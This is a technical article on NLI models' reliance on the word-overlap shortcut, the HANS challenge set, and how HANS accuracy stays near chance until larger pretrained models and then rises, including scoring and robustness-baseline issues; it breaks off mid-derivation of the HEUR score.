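# Flat-then-rising accuracy on natural language inference challenge sets such as HANS

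## Natural language inference, the word-overlap shortcut and the HANS test

Flat-then-rising accuracy is a pattern in the test scores of language models trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As these models steadily improved on ordinary test questions, their scores on HANS, a test designed so that simple word-matching fails, at first stayed close to the level of guessing. The HANS scores rose only with stronger models.

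### The task and its data

An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, contradiction means that it is false whenever the premise is true, and neutral means that neither holds. These labels follow ordinary reading rather than strict logic, so the premise entails the hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would normally take the hypothesis to be true.

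Three pairs from the dataset that most of this research uses illustrate the three labels. "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", although one of the four people who checked that pair called it entailment, which suggests that the boundaries between labels are not always clear.

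*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the MNLI dataset, also written MultiNLI. Its premises come from ten kinds of English text, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. For each premise, a paid crowdworker wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The dataset has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Because each premise has one hypothesis of each kind, the labels are about equally common, and always guessing the most frequent label scores 36.5% on the matched test set.

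Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in the training data. The matched development and test sets draw on those five, and the mismatched sets draw on the other five. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples collected like the training data, and for MNLI it usually means accuracy on the matched development set. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source or construction. Although the mismatched sets use different genres, crowdworkers wrote them under the same scheme, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) treats both the matched and mismatched sets as in-distribution and HANS as out-of-distribution.

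Most of these models learn in two stages, a method that BERT, a model from Google, made standard. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained the model on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the word pieces in a passage and hides most of those, and the model has to recover the originals from the text on both sides. The model also learns to judge whether one stretch of text followed another or came from a random place in the corpus. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained parameters, adds one small output layer for the labels and adjusts everything on labelled examples, here MNLI's. An hour of fine-tuning on a single specialised Google processor was enough for any task in the paper. BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions at 110 million parameters, reached 84.6% on the matched MNLI test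 set and 83.4% on the mismatched one.

### Three rules that often work

A model can get a score like that without working out what either sentence means if some simpler feature of the pair tends to match the right label. One such feature is the number of words the sentences share. In the air-traffic pair, ten of the hypothesis's eleven words also appear in the premise, compared with three of eight in the girlfriend pair and one of ten in the vegetarian pair. Word overlap does tend to go along with the label, though these three pairs are too few to prove it.

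*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three heuristics that exploit word overlap. The lexical overlap heuristic, which this report calls the overlap shortcut, predicts entailment if all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, in any order. The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic predicts it if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, meaning a full subtree of its parse tree. All three give the right answer on many sentences but fail on others.

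| Rule | Entailment is correct | Entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

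The three rules are nested. The words of a grammatical unit stand next to one another, so every constituent is also a subsequence, and a subsequence contains only words from the premise, so every subsequence has full overlap. If *C*, *S* and *L* are the sets of hypotheses that the constituent, subsequence and overlap rules accept for a given premise, *C* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *L*. The reverse does not hold. For example, "The lawyer danced" is a run of words in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a unit there, because it was the senator who danced. A model that follows the overlap shortcut will therefore make every mistake in the right-hand column, while a model that follows only the constituent rule need only make the last.

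The word "all" in the definition matters. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They sorted the pairs of SNLI, an older NLI dataset built on image captions, by overlap and tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI on them. On pairs where the right answer was not entailment, accuracy was 13.3% when overlap was complete and 83.0% when it was between 80% and just under 100%. A single hypothesis word missing from the premise was often enough to keep the model from wrongly predicting entailment.

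### Why MNLI teaches the rules

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each rule applies and counted how often the rule gives the correct label. The first row's counts include the second's, which include the third's.

| Rule | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
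| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A learner that adopts the overlap shortcut is therefore right about nine times in ten where the shortcut applies. The 261 exceptions are counterexamples, pairs with high word overlap whose correct label is not entailment, but they are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these without giving up the shortcut by learning a second crude rule, that a negation in the premise alone signals contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, or roughly one training example in 3,000. An example of this kind is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

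Subtracting one row from the next shows that only 14 pairs in the whole training set contradict the subsequence rule without also contradicting the constituent rule. Sentences like the one about the senator and the lawyer are almost absent from the data.

There is evidence that models do fall back on negation. In a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) tested five networks of an older type that reads a sentence word by word. They used 88 pairs modelled on "Alice believes Mary is lying" and "Alice believes Mary". The networks scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI and between 3% and 24% on the new pairs. Most of the correct answers were for pairs with an irrelevant negation in the premise. When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, accuracy fell to 3% or less for every network.

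McCoy and Linzen conjecture that such counterexamples are rare because of how crowdworkers write. When asked for a sentence that is definitely incorrect, they suggest, hardly anyone thinks of copying a misleading run of words from the premise, because it is much more natural to change a fact or insert a "not". If so, any dataset collected this way will have the same scarcity. The exact number depends on what one counts as a counterexample. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports only 727 HANS-like examples, 85% of them of the lexical overlap kind, among nearly 393,000 training pairs.

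### How HANS works

MNLI's own test sets also contain few counterexamples, so McCoy and colleagues generated some. HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, is a challenge set, a test in which a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates whose correct label is entailment and five whose correct label is non-entailment, and filled each template with 1,000 different combinations of words. The 30 templates produce 30,000 pairs, 15,000 with each label. In every pair, all the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. For example, the template "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, yields pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

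HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label, leaving two labels, so chance is 50%. A model that always follows the overlap shortcut gets every entailment example right and every non-entailment example wrong, which also comes to 50% overall. Accuracy on the two halves therefore has to be read separately to distinguish the shortcut from guessing.

The designers took some care to leave no other way of getting the answers right, or of getting them wrong for an uninteresting reason:

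- The three groups of examples do not run into each other. In the lexical overlap group the hypothesis is never a subsequence or constituent of the premise, and in the subsequence group it is never a constituent.
- Both sentences are plausible. "The student read the book" with "The book read the student" would be easy to reject because books do not read. The core vocabulary therefore consists of nouns that make sensible subjects for every verb, or sensible objects for every verb that takes one.
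- The verbs are familiar in the relevant use. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", one has to know that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction a template calls for.

Many of the templates also come in pairs, one in which the premise entails the hypothesis and one in which it does not. For example, the passive premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". A model that predicts non-entailment whenever the premise is passive therefore gains no accuracy overall.

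Three linguists who did not know the test answered 97% of HANS questions correctly, so the questions are not simply too hard. Ninety-five crowdworkers answered 76% correctly, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for crowdworkers on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so the overlap shortcut does not explain their errors. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) still uses HANS as a diagnostic for fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models.

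### Four models in 2019

McCoy and colleagues chose three of their four models to match the three rules. DA (Decomposable Attention) aligns the words of the two sentences without access to word order, so it should be prone to the lexical overlap rule. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, so one might expect it to follow the subsequence rule. SPINN builds phrases using a parse tree supplied with the sentence, so the units it works with are constituents. The fourth model was BERT-base, then among the best models on MNLI and the only one of the four with BERT's kind of large-scale pretraining. All four were trained on MNLI and then tested on HANS without further training.

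| Model | MNLI test | Entailment half | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | Overall HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

The figures for the entailment half and for HANS overall are averages over its equal parts. All four models were close to perfect on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, but nine of their twelve scores were below 10% on examples where it gives the wrong one. The expected match between model and rule did not appear. All four models failed on all three kinds of example, as would be expected if they used only the overlap shortcut.

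MNLI accuracy, in the first column, ranges over 17 points, while overall HANS accuracy, in the last, ranges over about five. The models also rank differently on the two, with SPINN worst on MNLI but second best on HANS. McCoy and colleagues take SPINN's small lead over DA and ESIM on HANS as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the rules, which a model with the right built-in structure can pick up. Because the differences are only a few points and there is one model of each kind, the results are at most weak evidence for this interpretation.

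BERT's 16% on lexical overlap averages very uneven results. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", 25% on sentences with prepositional phrases, and 18% on sentences with relative clauses. It scored 0% on passives and on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". Its results on the constituent cases were just as uneven. When the hypothesis was a clause introduced by "if" or "unless" in the premise, BERT rejected it about half the time, but it never rejected a hypothesis taken from the main clause of such a sentence.

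Even the 39% somewhat overstates how well BERT distinguished entailment from non-entailment in conjunctions. It answered non-entailment for 39% of the conjunction examples where that was correct, but also for 23% of those where it was wrong. Its accuracy on the conjunction template in the entailment half was therefore 77%, while almost every other template there came out near 100%.

The zero on subject and object is the more puzzling result, because a separate study had found the same pretrained BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is hard to do without knowing which noun is the subject. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model very probably had the grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information for inference. They caution that BERT differed from the other three models in both its design and the amount of text it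 was trained on, so either could explain its modest advantage.

Later runs of the same model show the same imbalance, but the exact figures differ. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with standard fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the lexical overlap part of the non-entailment half. Rajaee and colleagues reported 84.2% on MNLI, 63.9% on HANS and 29.3% on the whole non-entailment half. Stronger pretrained models brought much larger gains.

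## The accuracy curve from small to large fine-tuned models

The larger gains begin abruptly. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned models of very different sizes on MNLI. The models included six versions of BERT, from BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) to BERT-large (340 million), and two versions of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. They measured each model's accuracy on the matched MNLI development set and on all of HANS, averaged over three training runs.

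| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS | HANS points per MNLI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5% | 50.0% | |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3% | 51.0% | 0.12 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5% | 50.4% | −0.14 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6% | 51.0% | 0.20 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7% | 54.0% | 0.72 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9% | 72.0% | 8.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 0.69 |
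| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3% | 80.0% | 2.4 |

The last column is the slope of the curve, which is the change in HANS accuracy divided by the change in MNLI accuracy, both measured from the row above.

### Flat part, bend and rising part

HANS accuracy stays near 50% from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the flat part of the curve. It rises by only 1.0 point while MNLI accuracy rises by 15.2, or about 0.07 HANS points per MNLI point. Small changes within this range, such as the drop of about half a point from BERT-mini to BERT-small, mean little. BERT-tiny scored 50.0% with no measurable spread between runs, as would a model that gave the same answer to every pair.

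The bend, where HANS accuracy starts to climb, lies around BERT-base in this table. BERT-base scores three points above BERT-medium on HANS. In the rising part, BERT-large scores 2.2 points higher than BERT-base on MNLI and 18.1 points higher on HANS, a slope more than a hundred times that of the flat part. On MNLI alone, BERT-large would look like a modest improvement.

The step from BERT-large to RoBERTa-base replaces the pretraining data and shrinks the model by almost two thirds, so the low slope between them does not show the effect of size alone and is not a second flat part of the curve. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better to HANS only past a certain threshold.

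*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* also reports results for models without pretraining. A BERT-base trained from random weights scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS. ESIM, an older network that McCoy and colleagues had tested, scored 78.1% and 49.1% in results taken from earlier work. Both models are on the flat part of the curve. The BERT-base without pretraining has 25 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny but did no better on HANS, so more parameters alone are not enough to reach the rising part.

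The same study also fine-tuned four pretrained models. BERT-large scored 71.4% on HANS, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%, each within three points of its score in the table above. BERT-base scored 62.5%, more than eight points higher than in the table. The two research groups therefore got similar results at both ends of the curve but different results for BERT-base, where the curve bends.

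### The straight line in image classification

A bend like this would be unexpected in image classification, where accuracy on new data tends to follow ordinary accuracy closely. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of test sets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and tested again on a later reproduction of it, the fit had an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a larger collection, and tested on its reproduction, *R*² was 0.996.

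Simple methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line. The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but anyone who knew the line could predict how much.

Miller and colleagues draw these plots on probit axes. The probit of an accuracy *p*, written Φ⁻¹(*p*), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The HANS curve still bends on probit axes, with a slope of about 0.06 from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium and about 5.3 from BERT-base to BERT-large, so the bend does not come from plotting plain percentages. A straight line through all eight models in the table has an *R*² of about 0.73 on these axes,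 which is a rough figure with so few models but far below 0.99.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in one simple case, and the proof helps to show why HANS might be different. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and that the inputs for each are points in *d* dimensions scattered around a centre, +*μ* for one label and −*μ* for the other, with spread *σ*. A linear classifier that separates them along a direction *θ* of length 1 has accuracy Φ(*θ·μ*/*σ*). The new data have centres ±(*αμ* + *β*Δ), where Δ is a random direction, and spread *γσ*. Putting these into the same formula gives

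Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (*β*/*γσ*) · *θ·*Δ

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any *θ* chosen independently of it. The last term therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*, leaving a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*.

The last term may not vanish for HANS. McCoy and colleagues built the test to oppose a rule they suspected models of using, which corresponds to a Δ that points against *θ*. Miller and colleagues observe that the relationship can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models picks the shift. They add that pretrained models can lie above the line that other models follow if their pretraining data contains information about Δ. The HANS curve has both features. However, the theorem is about linear classifiers and Gaussian data, so it can only suggest an explanation for BERT.

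Their results with pretrained image models were mixed. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10 and satellite photographs, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs from camera traps. The trend can even slope downwards, with out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy training data are combined with irrelevant features, and also when the data contain shortcuts.

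### Extending the flat line to RoBERTa-large

If a line describes ordinary models, a model's distance above it is a natural measure of extra robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls this distance effective robustness. The method fits a baseline *β*(*x*), the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy *x*, to models trained without any special robustness technique. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

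*ρ*(*f*) = out-of-distribution accuracy of *f* − *β*(in-distribution accuracy of *f*)

The flat part of the HANS curve can serve as such a baseline. A line through BERT-tiny and BERT-medium gives *β*(*x*) = 50.0 + 0.067 · (*x* − 64.5). For RoBERTa-large, with *x* = 90.3, it predicts 51.7%, or 52.1% on probit axes. RoBERTa-large scored 80.0%, so its effective robustness is about 28 points. The same calculation gives under 3 points for BERT-base, 21 for BERT-large and 22 for RoBERTa-base.

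These large numbers mean something different from what they would mean for images. On ImageNet, subtracting the baseline removes the accuracy that a better ordinary model would have gained anyway. On HANS, the baseline rises by less than two points between BERT-tiny and RoBERTa-large, so effective robustness is close to HANS accuracy minus 50.

The baseline may also result from a shortcut, since a model that follows the overlap rule gets 50% on HANS whether it scores 65% or 80% on MNLI. If the small BERT models follow this rule, their line doesn't show how general inference skill transfers to new sentences. The 28 points then measure how far RoBERTa-large scores above the overlap rule, but don't show whether that gap is surprising for a model that good at MNLI.

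The choice of baseline models matters just as much. RoBERTa-large had no special robustness training either, so by the original definition it belongs among the models used to fit the baseline. A line drawn through BERT-base and BERT-large instead predicts 109% accuracy for RoBERTa-large, which is impossible, or 96% on probit axes. The model's effective robustness is then −16 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* warns that the baseline may follow different trends on other kinds of data and may depend on properties such as a model's architecture.

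Differences in training data complicate the measure for images too. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual baseline uses a single in-distribution accuracy, and that models trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, have shown unprecedented gains over it. BERT-large and the small networks without pretraining are mismatched in a similar way, because all of them were trained on MNLI but BERT-large was also pretrained on billions of words of other text.

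### The same MNLI accuracy with different HANS accuracy

Any baseline of this kind assumes that MNLI accuracy predicts HANS accuracy. This is roughly true for models with low MNLI accuracy. Bhargava and colleagues report 17 results from models that scored 80% or less on MNLI, and none exceeds 53% on HANS. The models include Siamese networks, which encode the premise and hypothesis separately before comparing them. One built on BERT-large reached 78.7% on MNLI and 52.5% on HANS.

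The assumption fails above 80%. The following results, all from the same paper, differ by at most four points in MNLI accuracy, but their HANS scores range from 51% to 78%.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with adapters | 82.6% | 51.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| BERT-base, HuggingFace program | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| BERT-base, second program | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large with adapters | 84.8% | 57.2% |
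| BERT-large, HuggingFace program | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa-base with adapters | 86.3% | 57.2% |
| BERT-large, second program | 86.5% | 77.8% |

ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights across layers. ALBERT-base scored 0.7 points lower than BERT-base on MNLI but 12.6 points higher on HANS. It has about 11 million parameters, as few as BERT-mini, which was still on the flat part of the curve with 51.0% accuracy on HANS. Across model families, therefore, parameter count predicts HANS accuracy no better than MNLI accuracy does.

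Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters did slightly better on MNLI than the fully fine-tuned BERT-large but almost 15 points worse on HANS. Each adapter result comes from a single run, but all four adapter models, including RoBERTa-large at 75.9%, scored lower on HANS than the same model with full fine-tuning.

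The training software alone can make as large a difference. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with both HuggingFace's standard program and their own, which used the same type of optimiser and similar learning rates. After four passes through the training data with their own program, BERT-base averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs, compared with 54% with HuggingFace's, although MNLI accuracy differed by only about 0.3 points. The researchers do not isolate the cause, though they stress that better generalisation requires longer fine-tuning.

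Changing the program raised HANS accuracy by about 1 point for BERT-medium, 15 for BERT-base, 6 for BERT-large, 5 for RoBERTa-base and 2 for RoBERTa-large. Details of training thus matter most for BERT-base, the model at the bend, which is also where the two research groups disagreed. With the second program, the steep climb starts one model earlier. From BERT-medium to BERT-base, HANS accuracy rises by 17 points while MNLI accuracy rises by 4. BERT-tiny, mini, small and medium still score between 50% and 52.3% on HANS, so the curve keeps its flat part and only the position of the bend changes.

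HANS scores for BERT-base are hard to compare across papers. Bhargava and colleagues found published scores ranging from 50.0% to 62.5% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses three passes through the data to match earlier work, but notes that training for more than ten significantly improves HANS accuracy in all of its settings.

This affects how to interpret results from methods designed to remove shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, a procedure that finds shortcuts automatically and trains BERT-base to discount them raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, while MNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points. This 11-point gain is smaller than the gap between Bhargava and colleagues' two programs, neither of which tried to remove shortcuts. The comparison within *UNMASK* is still informative, but its 63.8% is not evidence that the method beats ordinary fine-tuning done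 another way.

Such methods can also lower the score before they raise it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses an ensemble of models to reduce reliance on shortcuts. HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6% with the first added member and reached 62.3% only with six. The paper compares the initial drop to Whac-a-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Miller and colleagues found a similar scatter outside language, in the tissue-image dataset Camelyon17. Models are trained to detect tumours, then tested on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. As on the upper part of the HANS curve, models with good in-distribution accuracy can get almost any score on the other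 test.

### Where later encoders end

BERT and RoBERTa were released in 2018 and 2019, and their scores are now out of date. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters and tested them on HANS and many other datasets. DeBERTa-v3-base, a later, moderately sized encoder from Microsoft with 184 million parameters, scored 89.7% on MNLI and 98.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS. That part includes swapped subjects and objects, which BERT-base had never recognised in 2019.

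The other two parts of HANS remained much harder. Gupta and colleagues compared models trained on three datasets, counting only those that scored at least 85% on their own in-distribution test. The best scores were 70.3% on the subsequence part and 71.2% on the constituent part, both from models trained on SNLI, the older dataset of image captions. Models trained on MNLI scored no higher.

The same list gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this figure repeats the lexical overlap result and cannot be an overall score. Each of the three parts contains 10,000 pairs, so even a hypothetical model with the best result on every part would average only 80.1%. DeBERTa-v3-base therefore scored at most about 80% overall in these experiments, roughly what RoBERTa-large had reached in 2021 and slightly above the crowdworkers' 76%. Newer encoders reached near-perfect accuracy on lexical overlap, a third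 of the test, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. However, the researchers trained all models for only three passes, and longer training might have raised accuracy on the two weaker parts.

Different training data raised one model's accuracy well above that level. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B, a Google model with about 11 billion parameters, on WANLI, an NLI dataset they consider higher quality. It scored 92.0% on HANS, with 99.0% on lexical overlap, 97.8% on subsequences and 79.1% on constituents. The same model scored at most 70.3% on subsequences after training on MNLI or SNLI, so size cannot explain the difference. Its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, but this was measured on WANLI's own test set, so the result does not belong on a curve with MNLI accuracy on the horizontal axis.

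Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly returned to models near the size where accuracy starts to rise, with BERT-base as a familiar example of a model that takes shortcuts, and has added few results for larger models. Some studies do apply the older method to much larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) adds a classification layer to Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model more than 60 times the size of BERT-base, fine-tunes it on MNLI's three labels and uses HANS to check whether it takes the same shortcuts.

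## How scoring shapes the curve

The curve plots each model's overall HANS accuracy, and models that behave in opposite ways can get the same score. This matters most near 50%, where the curve is flat.

### Three behaviours behind 50%

Suppose a model answers entailment with probability *q*, regardless of which half of HANS a pair comes from. It gets a share *q* of the entailment half right and a share 1 − *q* of the non-entailment half. The halves are equal in size, so its overall accuracy is

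½ · *q* + ½ · (1 − *q*) = 50%

whatever the value of *q*. Very different models therefore tie:

| Behaviour | *q* | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers entailment | 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses evenly among MNLI's three labels | 1/3 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Always answers non-entailment | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that guesses among three labels leans towards non-entailment, because HANS counts two of them as non-entailment. Bhargava and colleagues point this out and therefore report the average of the accuracies for the two HANS labels.

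Models on the flat part of the curve are usually following a consistent rule rather than guessing, even though their overall accuracy is near chance. The published results mostly fit the first row. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested scored between 95% and 99% on the entailment half, where guessing among three labels would give 33%.

### From three labels to two

HANS has only two labels because McCoy and colleagues often could not tell whether their own sentence pairs were neutral or contradictory. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the actor might have helped the judge as well, or a contradiction, since most readers would infer that he did not.

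A model trained on MNLI gives a probability for each of three labels, which the scorer has to reduce to entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The alternative is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compare the sum with the entailment probability.

The two methods can give opposite answers. If a model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, taking the top label gives entailment, but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities gives non-entailment, with 0.60.

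Switching from the top label to the sum can only turn entailment answers into non-entailment answers. If entailment is not the top label, some other label has at least as much probability, so both methods give non-entailment. If entailment has more than half the probability, both give entailment. They differ only when entailment is the top label with a probability between one third and one half. The switch can therefore lower accuracy on the entailment half and raise it on the non-entailment half without any change in the model.

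McCoy and colleagues compared the two methods and found little difference, because their models almost always gave more than 50% of the probability to one label. That may not hold for a less confident model, such as an ensemble that averages the probabilities of disagreeing members, or after temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 3, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24. The top label stays the same, but if that label is entailment, the summed answer changes to non-entailment.

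Models may also favour entailment when their confidence is low. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base for four passes through MNLI and selected training examples on which the models had low confidence. They then inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted characters in 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment examples and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradiction examples, depending on the model and the type of edit. If many of the new entailment answers had probabilities below one half, adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction together would change those answers to non-entailment.

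A third option is to merge the labels before training. McCoy and colleagues retrained all four models on MNLI with neutral and contradiction combined, so that about two thirds of the training examples were non-entailment. The models still answered entailment for nearly every HANS pair, and none scored above 54% overall. A preference for the most common training label would have produced the opposite result. On non-entailment cases, BERT's accuracy fell from 16% to 4% for lexical overlap and rose from 16% to 20% for constituent, but single runs can easily differ by that much.

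### The HEUR score

If overall accuracy hides what a model does on each half, an obvious remedy is to compare the halves. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, did this for the lexical overlap part of HANS, which has 5,000 entailment pairs and 5,000 non-entailment pairs. They define a model's HEUR score, short for heuristic score, as

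HEUR = accuracy on entailment pairs − accuracy on non-entailment pairs

A model that always follows the overlap shortcut scores 100, and a model that does equally well on both kinds of pair scores 0. Bandel and colleagues treat lower scores as better.

They fine-tuned each model on MNLI six times, using three seeds at one learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) and three at a slightly higher rate. They tested the models after one epoch (one full pass through the training data) and again after six. Each cell below gives the median of the six runs after one epoch, then after six epochs. The overall column averages the two kinds of pair.

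| Model | MNLI | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | Overall | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 50.1 → 50.2 | 99.7 → 94.9 |
| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 49.5 → 49.5 | 91.3 → 28.4 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 49.0 → 52.3 | 71.2 → 37.1 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
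| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59.4 → 75.3 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 54.6 → 87.4 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 90.6 → 96.0 | 18.4 → 4.2 |

After one epoch, BERT-tiny and BERT-base both answer entailment almost every time. After six epochs, BERT-mini answers entailment for about 64% of the entailment pairs and the same share of the non-entailment pairs, so its overall accuracy is still 50%. The flat part of the curve therefore includes some models that no longer follow the shortcut consistently but have not learned a better way to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

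BERT-base's HEUR score falls by 75 points between the first and sixth epochs, while its overall accuracy rises by about two. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models tend to adopt the overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later. BERT-base did come to answer non-entailment much more often, but a 35-point loss on entailment pairs nearly offset its 40-point gain on non-entailment pairs.

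A little algebra explains how HEUR can improve so much while accuracy barely moves. Let *H* be the share of entailment pairs that a model calls entailment, and *F* the share of non-entailment pairs that it calls entailment. Its accuracy on non-entailment pairs is 1 − *F*, so

HEUR = *H* − (1 − *F*) = *H* + *F* − 1

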